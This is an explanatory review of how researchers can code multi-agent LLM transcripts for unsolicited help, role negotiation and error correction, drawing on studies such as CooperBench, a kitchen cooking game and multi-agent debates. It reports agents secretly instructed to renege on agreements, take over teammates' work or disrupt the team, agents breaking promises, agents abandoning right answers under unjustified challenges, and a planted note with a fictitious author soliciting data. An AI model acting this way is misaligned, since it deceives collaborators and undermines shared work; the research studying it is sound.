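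For five of the models, Eichhorn and colleagues also varied how many of the eight functions the agents had in common (none, four or all) and how many inputs they could try per function (4, 8, 16 or 32). Luna's agents never posted. The other four models posted more on average when their agents shared functions, and the effect was clearest for Astra. Transcripts from Sol's runs with 16 tries show that the difference arose mostly after agents had read a message from a peer. Before that, they posted 3.6 times per run when they shared all their functions and 3.4 times when they shared none. Afterwards, they posted 31.8 and 7.7 times. In one run without shared functions, a Sol agent answered a proposal to pool data by pointing out that the values did not match, and did not post again. The later posts are better evidence of help than the early ones, because by then the sender had some reason to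 think its data would be useful to others.

Terra and Fable posted more when they had few tries, while Sol and Astra posted most, and gained most from the board, when they had 8 or 16. With only four, Sol and Astra often asked for general advice and rarely for particular data. With 32, the gains largely disappeared, and one Sol agent reasoned that its own tries were probably enough. Among Sol's agents with all functions in common, 46% read a peer's message when they had four tries, 80% with 16 and 46% with 32. For Fable, the share fell from 30% with four tries to zero with 16 or more.

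These results show that some models share information without being told to, but they are limited as evidence of help. GPT-6 Astra assigned all the DAMSL labels, including those for messages from copies of itself, and no human checked them. It did not see the models' names, but the differences between the profiles could still partly reflect how it labels messages. More seriously, the researchers recorded what agents posted and read but not whether they used what they read. In a few transcripts the researchers inspected, agents clearly built on a peer's data, and the rise in scores makes it likely that others did too, but the share of posts that helped anyone is unknown.

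The study covers only one kind of task, and copies of one model may find it unusually easy to work together. Posting also did not use up any of the agents' tries, and agents may help less when helping uses up their resources. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models withhold information even when sending it would take nothing away from them.

### Hard cases

On the message board, one agent asked whether everybody had the same task IDs, and a peer replied that they did. The question named no one, so it is unclear whether the peer's reply counts as solicited. Kendrick and Drew's recordings include a similar case. A man who has rolled a cigarette asks whether anybody has a lighter. A friend mentions one in her room, and he then asks another friend by name to pass some matches. His first question was a request, although it did not oblige any one person to act. The sample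 codebook above treats a request to the group as a request to every member, so the answer about task IDs is solicited. It still helps to mark such answers separately, because an agent that replies when three others could have done so has shown more initiative than one that was asked by name. If the reply also includes something nobody asked about, such as a script for comparing the IDs, the coder can label that part as unsolicited.

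Open requests also need an end point. If an agent writes "share anything useful" at the start of a run, a coder who reads this literally would have to count every later contribution as solicited. The codebook could treat a request as expired once the agent has what it needed, or as covering only the problem under discussion when the agent made it.

In Eichhorn and colleagues' experiment with the note in a shared folder, agents that complied with the note's request for data did so voluntarily, but their help was solicited. Since the note's supposed author did not exist, their data could only have helped the other agents in the run.

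A post that nobody reads does not count as help given, because it serves no other agent's task. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, cite earlier work showing that a signal can carry information about its sender without affecting its receiver. Fable's unread summaries, for example, show that the agent was willing to publish its results, but they helped no other agent. A coder can record separately whether a message was posted, read and used. Help can still count when the teammate never notices it. If an agent repairs a teammate's code and the program then runs, the repair has served the teammate's task.

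Agents often benefit from the help they give. Each agent in Eichhorn and colleagues' study was trying to raise its own score, and one that posted its data may have hoped to get data in return. The definition does not exclude such help, and a coder could rarely establish the motive anyway. The coder can instead ask whether the agent would have needed to do the same thing if it had been working alone. An agent that repairs a shared settings file because its own program won't start would have needed to do so, so the repair isn't unsolicited help even if four teammates benefit. An agent working alone would have no reason to post its data on a board, so posting it counts as unsolicited help, with a note that the helper stood to gain. Researchers interested in altruism can then leave such cases out, while those who study coordination will probably want to keep them.

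An offer does not count as help if the agent never follows through, which can happen for several reasons. One agent on the board wrote, "Happy to share full code if useful". If nobody accepts an offer like this, the agent has not broken its word. Another wrote, "I will share observed patterns/models", which is a commitment, and the coder should be able to check in the log whether the agent kept it. If it didn't, the run may have ended first, since each agent had at most 160 steps. The coder should therefore distinguish offers that nobody accepted, promises the agent had no time to keep, and promises it had time to keep but didn't. Only the last are evidence that the agent's words were more cooperative than its actions.

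Help is sometimes unwanted. In one of Kendrick and Drew's recordings, a man mutters "oh god" as he tries to sign a form on his knee. A friend holds out a stack of papers for him to lean on, and he declines, saying "I'll cope." This is easy to code as a refused offer. Coding is harder when the helper acts without offering first, for example by rewriting a teammate's function, and the teammate then restores the old version.

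The recipient's reaction doesn't settle whether such an act was help. *Feeling Gratitude and Depletion* notes that people may experience help as a threat to their self-esteem, so they may resent useful help. Agents may have different reasons for undoing a teammate's work, but they too can be wrong about whether it was an improvement. They can also welcome bad advice. In the invented Lapland example, C thanked B for the advice to delete negative temperatures, which ruined the data. A coder should therefore judge the act by its effect on the task and record the reaction separately. A correct repair that the teammate reverses then counts as rejected help, while B's advice doesn't count as help. Where neither version is better, as when an agent rewrites a report in a style it prefers, the coder has to go by what the report's owner wanted.

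## How can role negotiation be recognised in a transcript?

To recognise role negotiation, a coder has to look for a sequence of connected steps. One agent proposes who should do what, another responds, the agents confirm their agreement, and they keep to it in their later work.

### From proposal to finished work

Stevanovic (2012), in *Establishing joint decisions in a dyad*, used video recordings of workplace planning meetings to study how one person's proposal becomes a joint decision. She identified three components: access, agreement and commitment. Without them, a proposal may not lead to a decision. Applied to agents, access could mean that the recipient has read the proposal and knows enough about the work to judge it. Agreement would mean that the recipient approves the proposal, and commitment would mean that it undertakes to act on it. Di Eugenio, Jordan and colleagues, in *The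 agreement process*, similarly describe how people working together over a computer link reach joint commitment to a joint action.

A proposal names a job and an agent to do it, and leaves the other agent free to accept, refuse or make a counter-proposal. A counter-proposal then needs its own response. Acceptance is clearest when the recipient restates its own part, since "okay" may only acknowledge the message.

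Confirmation matters because agents often work at the same time, and their messages can cross. Suppose two agents simultaneously write to each other, "I'll do the tests and you do the documentation," and each then replies "Fine." Each has accepted the other's proposal, so both will write documentation and neither will write tests. A coder who counted proposals and acceptances would record two successful negotiations. One further message restating the split would have exposed the misunderstanding.

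Finally, the coder checks the log to see whether the agents kept to the split. If they renegotiated halfway through, the coder should compare each action with the agreement in force at the time. The coder could record the outcomes as follows.

| What the transcript contains | Code for the outcome |
|---|---|
| A proposal, an acceptance, and work that keeps to the split | Negotiated and kept |
| A proposal, an acceptance, and work that departs from the split | Negotiated, not kept |
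| Proposals and counter-proposals, but no acceptance | Negotiated, unresolved |
| A proposal without a reply, and work that follows it | Followed without negotiation |
| No proposal, and work that does not overlap | Split without negotiation |

### Splits that agents did not negotiate

Agents may divide their work because their prompts tell them to. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied teams of three agents that solved competition mathematics problems. A Planner broke the problem down, an Executor solved it, and a Reviewer decided whether to submit the answer. The researchers replaced the three role prompts with one identical prompt that mentioned no roles. With role prompts, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds, whichever model they used. Without role prompts, this happened in at least 85% of first rounds, which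 means the agents were mostly each solving the same problem.

The new prompt probably encouraged some of this duplication, because it asked every agent for its current best answer. Even so, the agents' division of labour depended heavily on their instructions, especially one that forbade the Planner to give an answer. Someone who read only the transcripts with role prompts could easily have concluded that the agents had organised themselves. The teams' first answers were no less accurate without the roles, so a division of labour does not necessarily indicate better teamwork.

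Yang and colleagues also tried enforcing the roles with a message format that gave the Planner no field for a final answer. The Planner never gave one, but a language model that judged some of the first rounds found that in 7 to 19% of them the agents still had not really divided the work. The Planner could do the calculation and leave out only the result. To decide whether agents kept to a division of work, a coder therefore has to check who did the work as well as who delivered the result.

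Agents can also negotiate who makes the decisions. In Yang and colleagues' teams, an evaluator that knew the correct solution checked each submitted answer and gave a hint if it was wrong, but only the Reviewer could approve a submission. When the researchers kept the role prompts for one model but submitted an answer every round whether or not the Reviewer approved, the share of initially wrong answers that the team eventually corrected rose from 20% to 61%. "You write it, and I'll decide when it's ready" is therefore a role proposal with two parts, who writes and who approves, and the partner may accept one and contest the other.

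In some experiments, the prompt requires agents to negotiate. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) describes simulated communities with a fixed negotiation phase. Agents may make short speeches, then propose how to divide the labour, with plans for themselves and up to three others. Each agent then makes a binding decision about its own work. The number of proposals in such a simulation is weak evidence of whether agents would negotiate unprompted. A coder could still learn from how often agents adopt the plans that others proposed for them.

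Distinguishing a proposal from an order is harder. "B, write the tests" is phrased as an order, but B may still object, and "Could you write the tests?" may be a polite order. B's response is a better guide than the grammar. If B contests the job, changes its terms or accepts it in words, the agents have negotiated, if only briefly. If B starts work without replying, the coder can record that B followed an instruction. If one agent assigns every job and nobody replies, the group has a leader, but the transcript contains no evidence of negotiation.

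Agents may also avoid duplicating work without discussing it, as they did in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*. When two agents wanted the same goal, each separately named which of them should have it, knowing that the other was an identical model with the same information. For five of the seven models, the two agents made the same choice on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts. For the other two, both Llama models, they did so in 71% and 61%. A neat division of work is therefore weak evidence of negotiation, particularly among copies of one model.

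### Two programmers with overlapping features

CooperBench gives two agents good reasons to negotiate as they add features to the same software. Khatua and colleagues based its 652 tasks on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature. The two features are compatible, but the researchers' own solutions to them conflict in 77% of tasks. The agents work at the same time and may take up to 100 actions each. The tests apply only to the merged program, so the agents are free to divide the two features differently.

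Khatua and colleagues also ran the tasks without the message channel to test whether messages helped. The table shows the percentage of tasks that succeeded. When an ordinary merge failed, the researchers tried keeping both agents' lines, then used a small language model to resolve any remaining conflicts.

| Model | Ordinary merge, no messages | Ordinary merge, with messages | After repairs, no messages | After repairs, with messages |
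|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| Average of five models | 8.6 | 10.7 | 17.6 | 17.1 |

With an ordinary merge, pairs running either of the two strongest models did better if they could talk. The advantage disappeared after the repairs, which helped the silent pairs more. The agents seem to have used their messages largely to prevent clashes that software could fix. This explains how messages could reduce conflicts without significantly raising the final success rate. The result therefore depends partly on the repair step, and a team without such software might gain more from talking.

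When agents set out a plan in their first turn, 29.4% of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% when they did not. The researchers did not choose which pairs planned, and pairs that planned early may have had easier tasks or run better models, so the difference does not show how many conflicts planning prevented.

In the successful runs, Khatua and colleagues found three patterns that they call role division, resource division and negotiation. In one example of role division, an agent proposed that it would handle multi-file editing and its partner would isolate the program's environment. It also asked the partner to stay out of the back end. The partner replied, "I won't touch the backend editor implementation", and restated its own job. Khatua and colleagues consider this mutual confirmation essential, because an agent working on a separate copy can easily miss or misread an announcement.

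In resource division, agents divide up files or lines of code. In one exchange, an agent announced that it would change lines 68 to 84 of a file, and the other promised to leave those lines alone and insert its own code below them. They agreed where to work but did not change which feature each would write. It makes sense to code such exchanges separately, because otherwise two agents that only avoid editing the same lines will appear to negotiate roles as much as two agents that exchange jobs.

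The example of negotiation comes closest to the full sequence, with a proposal, an acceptance, a confirmation and work that matches them. An agent noticed that the two plans overlapped and offered two complete ways to divide the work, specifying who would write each new class and who would make both available to the rest of the program. Its partner chose the first option and repeated who would write which class. The partner had already added a line that this option assigned to it, and the first agent then made both classes available, as it had proposed.

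Khatua and colleagues describe these behaviours as "not prompted or scaffolded", but they asked for one of them, resource division, in their prompt. They told agents to share their approach early "with specific line ranges", to discuss who would edit which lines, and to divide files into sections that did not overlap. They added such instructions after seeing agents treat coordination as optional in earlier versions. Resource division in these runs therefore mostly shows that agents followed instructions. The instruction to share plans early also affects how to interpret the figures on first-turn planning. Agents that exchanged jobs or offered a choice of plans did more than the prompt required.

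There is also little evidence that coders can recognise the three patterns reliably. Khatua and colleagues used GPT-5 to label failed runs for symptoms such as duplicated work and unanswered questions. Human experts separately labelled 50 runs with the same rules and agreed with GPT-5 on 48. For role division, resource division and negotiation, however, the study gives examples but no counts or figure for agreement between coders. It describes these patterns as rare and largely absent from failed runs, but without counts readers cannot tell how rare they were or how much more often they occurred in successful runs.

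The failed run described earlier gives a reason for doubt. Its agents exchanged ten messages and more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines. If they had happened to choose the same values for their code, the run might have served as an example of good resource division. For a fair comparison, coders would label successful and failed runs without knowing which were which.

The failure labels show why a coder has to check the log for what the agents did after a proposal. In 33% of the failed runs, the main problem was that both agents had written the same functionality. Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs by hand to find the underlying causes. In 42% of these, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it weren't doing it. In others, agents broke promises or left questions unanswered.

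Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article about the benchmark, recounts an exchange of this kind. One agent warned its partner that adding a certain header and the first agent's data type would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add both, along with a data type of its own. This reply is a refusal, because the partner says it will do the work it was asked to leave alone. A hurried coder might mistake it for an acceptance because it mentions everything the first agent was worried about. The merged program kept the partner's incorrect version of the first agent's data type.

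Coordination also became harder as groups grew. On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Four agents form six pairs, and the others may not know about a division of work that two of them have confirmed.

The low rate of negotiation in CooperBench's runs may no longer be typical, because newer models have superseded both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the Gemini 4 Argon agents planned their tests well on the message board. The abstract of a later version of the study, from October 2026, adds that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten, so splitting the work was not what made the tasks hard. That abstract no longer mentions the three patterns.

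### Seven models in a group chat

El Kandoussi looked for roles by comparing how often each agent showed certain behaviours. His study comprised 208 runs in 12 series and produced 13,786 messages. In the main series, seven different models and an eighth that was withdrawn discussed a fictional project. Two language models labelled each message with whichever of six flags applied, and a flag counted only if both assigned it.

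| Flag | What the message does |
|---|---|
| Phatic | Has fewer than 15 words and nothing of substance |
| Meta | Comments on the conversation itself |
| Lead | Assigns a task to another agent by name |
| Architecture | Names at least two technologies or tools |
| Agree | Names an agent and expresses agreement |
| Compensation | Refers to the withdrawn model in particular |

The first five flags make up an agent's behavioural profile. El Kandoussi compared profiles by cosine similarity. Two agents that use the flags in the same proportions score 1, even if one uses every flag twice as often, and two agents with no flags in common score 0.

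Average similarity was .56 (confidence interval .48 to .65) in the mixed groups and .85 (.80 to .89) in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But El Kandoussi tested only one model in uniform groups, and copies of another model might have differed more. Different models can also be expected to write differently, so the more interesting claim is that the differences arise from interaction within the group.

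The agents in the study came closest to renegotiating roles when they responded to the withdrawn model. El Kandoussi distinguished three levels of response: noting that the model was absent (eight of the 13 responses in the main series), taking over its work (two) and redistributing its work among the group (three). When he showed the agents one another's real model names, responses rose from about 0.6 per run to 2.4, and when he changed the order in which agents spoke, they rose to 3.5. How often agents responded thus depends heavily on details that have little to do with their willingness to cooperate.

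A redistribution is a role proposal, but the flag applies to a single message and does not record whether anyone accepted the proposal. Even the simplest level can be misleading. One message with this flag thanked another agent "for the heads up about the model decommissioning" and promised to look at alternatives, but did not assign any of the missing model's work.

### The isolation test

El Kandoussi also ran each model alone. Only 4.2% of messages in isolation had at least one of the five flags, compared with 64.3% in groups, and the phatic, meta, lead and agree flags never appeared. He concluded that the profiles emerge from interaction between agents and "are not pre-existing model defaults".

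The zeros prove less than this, because an agent can receive the lead flag only by assigning a task to another agent by name, and the agree flag only by naming an agent it agrees with. An agent on its own has nobody to name, so neither flag could appear, whatever caused the behaviour in groups. The definitions don't rule out the phatic and meta flags for a lone agent, but it has little reason to write "Got it." or comment on how a conversation is going. Agents may still bring the same habits to each group, like a person who takes charge of every meeting but can't do so while alone.

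The architecture flag is more informative, because an agent working alone can still name two technologies. It fell from 39% of messages in groups to 4% in isolation, so the group setting evidently changed what agents wrote about. They might have been negotiating, or they might have become more specific because they had other agents' technical suggestions to respond to.

A better control would show one agent the other agents' messages from an earlier run, so that it sees a group conversation but cannot influence it. If the agent assigns tasks and agrees as often as before, those flags reflect its reaction to a group conversation and do not require the others to respond to it. If it stops when nobody responds, there is better reason to think that its behaviour depends on real exchanges.

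The empty-prompt condition has a related weakness. Removing the two lines of instructions raised the mixed group's similarity from .56 to .89. Removing only the list of other agents left it at .56, and removing only the agent's own name raised it to .68, which was not a statistically significant difference. El Kandoussi concludes that agents need both different models and a minimal social context to develop different profiles.

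However, the empty prompt could raise similarity just by making agents less likely to use one another's names. Suppose two agents each name technologies in 40% of their messages. One also assigns tasks in 30%, and the other agrees with someone by name in 30%. Their similarity is .16 divided by .25, or .64. If both stop using names, their messages no longer trigger the lead and agree flags, and their similarity becomes 1, even though one may still assign tasks and the other may still agree. To rule this out, a researcher could recode the messages with versions of the two flags that do not require a name.

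### Do different profiles show negotiation?

Profiles can differ even when agents never communicate. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. When Riedl gave each agent a personality and a background, the agents developed stable differences in how they guessed. When he also asked them to think about what the others might do, their guesses began to complement one another. The agents could not have negotiated their parts, because they had no way to communicate.

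Riedl separated these effects by scrambling the data in two ways. He shuffled the guesses between agents, which destroys any pattern tied to a particular agent. He also shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which preserves each agent's own pattern but breaks its connection with what the others were doing at that moment. Profiles such as El Kandoussi's capture differences between agents, but not whether one agent's behaviour fits with what another has just done.

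The flags in the group chat also do not show when a negotiation takes place. In one message with the lead flag, an agent asked a colleague to update the development environment and told another to finish the payment system by Thursday. In a message with the agree flag, an agent shared the opinion that setting priorities was important but did not accept a job. A group could produce many messages of both kinds without settling who does what. El Kandoussi studied how the agents behaved in conversation and did not assess their work, so his results cannot show whether any agent kept to an assignment.

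A coder could look for role negotiation by linking each assignment to the named agent's next message and labelling that message as an acceptance, a counter-proposal, a refusal or no answer. Comparing runs would then help to separate negotiation from habit. If the same model takes charge of the budget in every run, whatever the others propose, it is probably acting out of habit. If it takes the budget in one run but gives it up in another because another agent asked for it, the agents have settled that role between them.

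## When has one agent corrected another's error?

An agent has corrected another's error if it identifies a real fault in the other's work or belief and one of them then fixes it. It has not corrected an error if nobody fixes the fault it points out, or if it persuades a teammate to change something that was already right.

### Who notices the trouble and who fixes it

Researchers who study human conversation treat correction as part of repair, the wider process by which people deal with problems in speaking, hearing and understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, studied recordings of everyday talk and found that people sometimes make repairs when there has been no error, as when they break off to search for a name, and let some real errors pass.

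Starting a repair is also different from completing it, and either step may be done by the speaker who caused the trouble or by someone else. Speakers mostly catch and fix their own slips before anyone else speaks. A listener who notices the trouble usually just shows where it is and leaves the fix to the speaker, even if the listener plainly knows the answer. In one recording, Ken talks about a "waider", Al asks "Wait-er?" and Ken replies "Waitress, sorry". In another, a man asked for the time says it is three o'clock, then changes his answer to two when his friend remarks, "I thought it was earlier".

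Neither Al nor the friend says anyone is wrong, so a coder who searched for accusations of error would miss both corrections. A coder could easily miss corrections between agents in the same way. If one agent asks, "Did you test this on an empty file?" and its teammate then finds a bug, the coder should record that the first agent started the correction and the teammate completed it.

Some corrections are even less visible. Albert and de Ruiter (2018), in *Repair*, describe a customer who asks a salesman about "wales". The salesman uses the word "threads" in his answer, and the conversation continues with that word. An agent can similarly correct a file name just by using the right one in its reply. The sample codebook's "fault named" would not apply, so counting such cases requires another code.

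In the recordings of people, listeners nearly always started a repair in the next turn, but an agent may discover a teammate's bug only when it runs the combined program, many messages later. The coder then has to search back for the original fault and link the complaint to it.

### Six steps from fault to fix

A full correction has six steps, which the coder can label separately. The table applies them to two exchanges from the invented Lapland transcript.

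| Step | What the coder looks for | A repairs B's date code | B complains about C's temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | An agent reports a problem | The code crashed | The data include readings below zero |
| Attributing | It identifies whose work or belief is at fault | B's code | C's code |
| Diagnosing | It explains the problem | Blank cells caused the crash | Negative readings are errors, which is false |
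| Proposing a fix | It suggests or makes a change | A adds a check | B asks C to delete the readings |
| Uptake | Another agent uses the correction | B reuses the check | C deletes the readings |
| Right fix | The change removes a real fault | The crash stops | C loses good data |

The complaint about the temperatures passes through the first five steps without correcting anything.

*When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of agents working alone, treats the start of an error, its recognition and recovery as separate steps. It found that an agent sometimes recovers in the ordinary course of its work, without diagnosing what went wrong. A teammate might likewise replace a broken function without explaining the fault. It therefore makes sense to require a real fault and a correct fix for a correction to count, but to treat an explicit diagnosis as optional.

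To judge how well a group corrects its errors, researchers also need to count the errors it left uncorrected. Khatua and colleagues gave their model coder separate labels for incorrect claims that agents corrected and those they did not, and required quotations as evidence. But the coder could assign at most one label to each conversation, so it could not record both a corrected and an uncorrected claim in the same run.

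*Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) measured how often pairs of agents recovered from errors in their reasoning. Two agents saw the same room from different positions and exchanged messages to answer a question about it. Among conversations in which the reasoning went wrong, pairs running Gemini 3 Pro recovered in 28% and pairs running Qwen3-VL-32B in 8%, compared with 79% for pairs of people. The rate does not distinguish an agent that corrects its partner from one that notices its own mistake. People also answered 95% of the questions correctly, so the few errors they made along the way may have been easier to fix.

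### Disagreement, blame and wrong corrections

In another of Schegloff and colleagues' recordings, Ben tells his friends to listen to the pigeons. Bill says, "Quail, I think." Ben considers this and decides that the bird is a pigeon after all. Bill has contested a claim and offered a replacement, but the transcript doesn't show which bird it was. The coder can record the disagreement and its outcome, but should leave open whether Ben was wrong. Agents that debate a matter of taste or an uncertain forecast produce many exchanges like this.

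Blame needs its own code because an agent can blame a teammate without helping anyone understand the problem. "B, your code is broken again" gives B no information about where to look. It may also be unfair, since the crash could have come from someone else's file.

A confident wrong correction is worse than unhelpful blame, because the recipient may act on it. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) calls it a "false alarm" when a system finds trouble where none exists. B's complaint about the temperatures is a false alarm that C accepted.

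It is hard to tell from the conversation alone whether one agent has corrected another's error or introduced one. *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes a debate in which two agents explained the right answer to a third, which admitted its mistake and changed its answer. If two wrong agents had talked a third out of the right answer, the messages might have looked much the same. Agents often talk a peer out of a right answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 487 cases in which an agent adopted a peer's answer. In 30% the agent went from wrong to right, in 34% from right to wrong, and in 36% from one wrong answer to another. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) also found more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

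An agent's willingness to revise its answers is poor evidence that it is good at accepting corrections. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models about 5,000 maths problems, roughly half of them solvable, and challenged every answer, right or wrong. On solvable problems, GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its right answers, but also more than 70% of its wrong ones. A DeepSeek model corrected 62 to 70% of its wrong answers, but kept only 57% of its right ones when the challenge was simply "Are you sure?" Since 95% of its original answers had been right, it changed about a thousand right answers and corrected fewer than a hundred wrong ones.

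These are older models, and the challenges came from a scripted user rather than another agent. Even so, the experiment shows why a study of error correction should include unjustified challenges. Without them, an agent that accepts every challenge will get the highest score.

### Four cooks and one bad teammate

Heo and colleagues coded several of these steps in their kitchen game. Four agents running GPT-5.4 mini had 180 seconds to serve as many onion-and-tomato soups as they could. Players 1 and 2 carried ingredients to the cutting boards, Player 3 took the slices to the pots, and Player 4 cooked and served. The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of three kitchen layouts, four versions of Player 2 and two prompts for monitoring teammates, for a total of 720 games.

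One version of Player 2 cooperated normally. The others had hidden instructions and misbehaved in about 30% of the relevant steps:

- The Reneger agreed to do a job and then did something else.
- The Misallocator did its own job but kept taking over parts of its teammates' jobs.
- The Disruptor kept its word and stayed in its role, but left food on inconvenient tables, which slowed everyone down.

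Agents could reply when a teammate addressed them, or start a conversation when the software detected a sign of trouble, such as an idle pot. The software did not identify the problem, so the agents had to work it out from the state of the kitchen, the chat and a record of recent actions.

The researchers coded each message on three dimensions. Attribution records whether the message directs the repair at Player 2 or at the situation. Action orientation records whether the message describes the problem, asks for an action or appeals to how players ought to behave. Locus records whether the speaker is changing its own plan or directing someone else. The message "Player 2, the pot is stalled—take it over" blames Player 2, describes the problem and gives an instruction.

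The table shows how many actions, out of a maximum of 250, passed before a teammate first said it had noticed the problem, and the percentage of games with at least one message that met each description. The percentages come from 90 games for each kind of fault, under the weaker of the two monitoring prompts.

| Player 2 | First awareness | Blames Player 2 | Blames and describes the problem | Blames, describes and instructs |
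|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reneger | Action 47 | 90% | 61% | 12% |
| Misallocator | Action 42 | 88% | 54% | 20% |
| Disruptor | Action 77 | 97% | 31% | 13% |

Teams blamed the Disruptor most often but described its fault least often. In 64 of its 90 games, agents repeated the same request, such as telling Player 2 to bring a tomato slice, without adding any information. When they did describe a problem, they mentioned the missing slices but not that Player 2 had earlier put them in the wrong place. A coder could usefully separate describing a symptom from identifying its cause. The study's own example of a complete correction includes "The pot is stalled", which describes only a symptom.

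The Misallocator was hard to blame because it looked busy and useful. When teammates challenged it, it gave replies such as "Wasn't this my job too?" The teammates often adjusted their own roles before they identified the Misallocator as the source of the conflict.

Random naming could also produce high rates of blame. The prompts told agents to address one player by name when they raised a problem. If each such message named one of the speaker's three teammates at random, six messages would name Player 2 at least once in 91% of games. Heo and colleagues coded only games with a misbehaving Player 2, so they did not measure how often agents blamed a Player 2 that had done nothing wrong.

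The low rates in the last column are misleading for a different reason. No message could change Player 2's misbehaviour, so instructions to Player 2 were useless, and a team could recover only if the others worked around it. With the Reneger, the speaker changed its own plan in 48% of correction messages, for example by taking over a job that Player 2 had promised to do. Such messages could help the team, but the last column excludes them because they gave Player 2 no instruction.

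### Does a diagnosis help the team recover?

Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover when one message both blames the right player and describes the problem. Teams with the Reneger sent such messages most often and showed the clearest rise in soups served after they noticed trouble, while teams with the Disruptor sent them least often and showed no clear rise.

This comparison rests on only three kinds of fault, and some are easier to see than others. Teammates can see a broken promise as soon as Player 2 walks the wrong way, and one of them can do the job instead. Misplaced food causes delays several steps later, so the fault is harder to describe and probably harder to make up for. The Disruptor's teams might have recovered just as poorly even if they had described the problem every time.

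The study's averages allow a fairer comparison between games with the same fault. Reneger games averaged 6.4 soups when a message combined blame and description, and about 4.8 when there was blame alone. The averages were 6.4 and 5.9 for the Misallocator, and 5.0 and 4.6 for the Disruptor. Games with diagnosis averaged more soups for all three faults, but the differences were smaller than the ordinary variation between games. The largest difference was about 1.6 soups, for the Reneger, while the standard deviation among Reneger games (a measure of how widely their results varied) was 2.8.

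Something other than diagnosis may also explain the Reneger's difference. The averages combine three kitchens, and an easier kitchen could have produced both more soup and more obvious faults. They also include soups that the team served before anyone sent the message. In the roughly 11 Reneger games with a message containing all three elements, teams served 8.7 soups on average, more than the average team served with a cooperative Player 2. These games were probably going unusually well anyway.

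A better test would be to pause matched games at the same moment, insert a message with or without a diagnosis, and count the soups each team serves afterwards. Researchers should also code diagnoses that agents build up over several messages, which Heo and colleagues acknowledge their single-message rule may miss, especially for the Disruptor.

The study also tested a stronger monitoring prompt, which told agents to name the responsible player, describe the problem and give an instruction. The table shows the average number of soups. The last column comes from a separate comparison of models, which used the same weaker prompt with GPT-5.4 mini.

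| Player 2 | Weaker prompt | Stronger prompt | Weaker prompt, model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 8.0 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

When Player 2 was cooperative, the stronger prompt cut output by more than a third. In the chat logs, agents seem to have mistaken ordinary delays for failures and issued unnecessary corrections. Each correction interrupted both the sender and the recipient.

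The benefits of the stronger prompt are less certain than this drawback. The gains with the Misallocator and the Disruptor almost disappear when compared against the averages in the last column, while the loss with a cooperative Player 2 remains large. The correction percentages cover only the weaker prompt, so they cannot show whether the stronger one made agents diagnose problems more often.

When Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model replaced GPT-5.4 mini, agents again took longest to detect the Disruptor, and it again did the most damage. This supports the idea that the kind of fault affects how easily agents notice it, whether or not diagnosis drives recovery.

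### When debates fail to correct an error

Agents in a debate have more time than cooks and can read one another's reasoning before they answer again, but they still often fail to correct errors. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects, usually with three, five or seven agents. In a typical debate, the agents first answered separately, then saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise their own answers for up to five rounds.

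The groups got 3,543 tasks wrong. Pitre and colleagues built a taxonomy of failures from the 3,211 that lasted more than one round, mostly using language models to assign the labels. A debate could have several labels. In 60% of these debates, agents reached premature consensus, settling on an answer without checking it independently. In 62%, they kept to a wrong interpretation after a correction or a competing interpretation had appeared. Other labels identify more precisely where a correction failed.

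| What happened | Step that failed | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Agents ignored a correction or adopted it only weakly | Uptake | 22% |
| Agents noticed a disagreement but did not settle it correctly | Diagnosis or uptake | 20% |
| Agents recalculated and were still wrong | Right fix | 17% |
| Agents made a correction and then reversed it or applied it inconsistently | Lasting uptake | 12% |
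| Agents made a superficial change without checking it | Right fix | 7% |

Some corrections are later reversed, so in addition to the six steps, the coder should check whether the correction still holds at the end of the run. A coder who stops reading when an agent writes "You're right, I'll change it" will count a success, although the old answer may return two rounds later.

The taxonomy also covers cases in which an agent had the right answer at the start but could not persuade the group. Across six sets of questions, 61% of debates began with a wrong majority, and only about a third of these ended with the right answer. In 13.5% of all debates, at least one agent in the minority started out right but the group finished wrong. In 5.8%, a correct minority faced a wrong majority and the group finished right. As group size increased from three to seven agents, the share of debates in which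 a correct minority failed rose from 11% to 18%, and the share in which one succeeded fell from 8% to 2.5%.

Suppression can occur even when the agent with the right answer doesn't give in. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents in a minority were more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one, so an agent may hold its position to the end and be outvoted. The coder should distinguish this from an agent abandoning the right answer, because only then has a false alarm succeeded.

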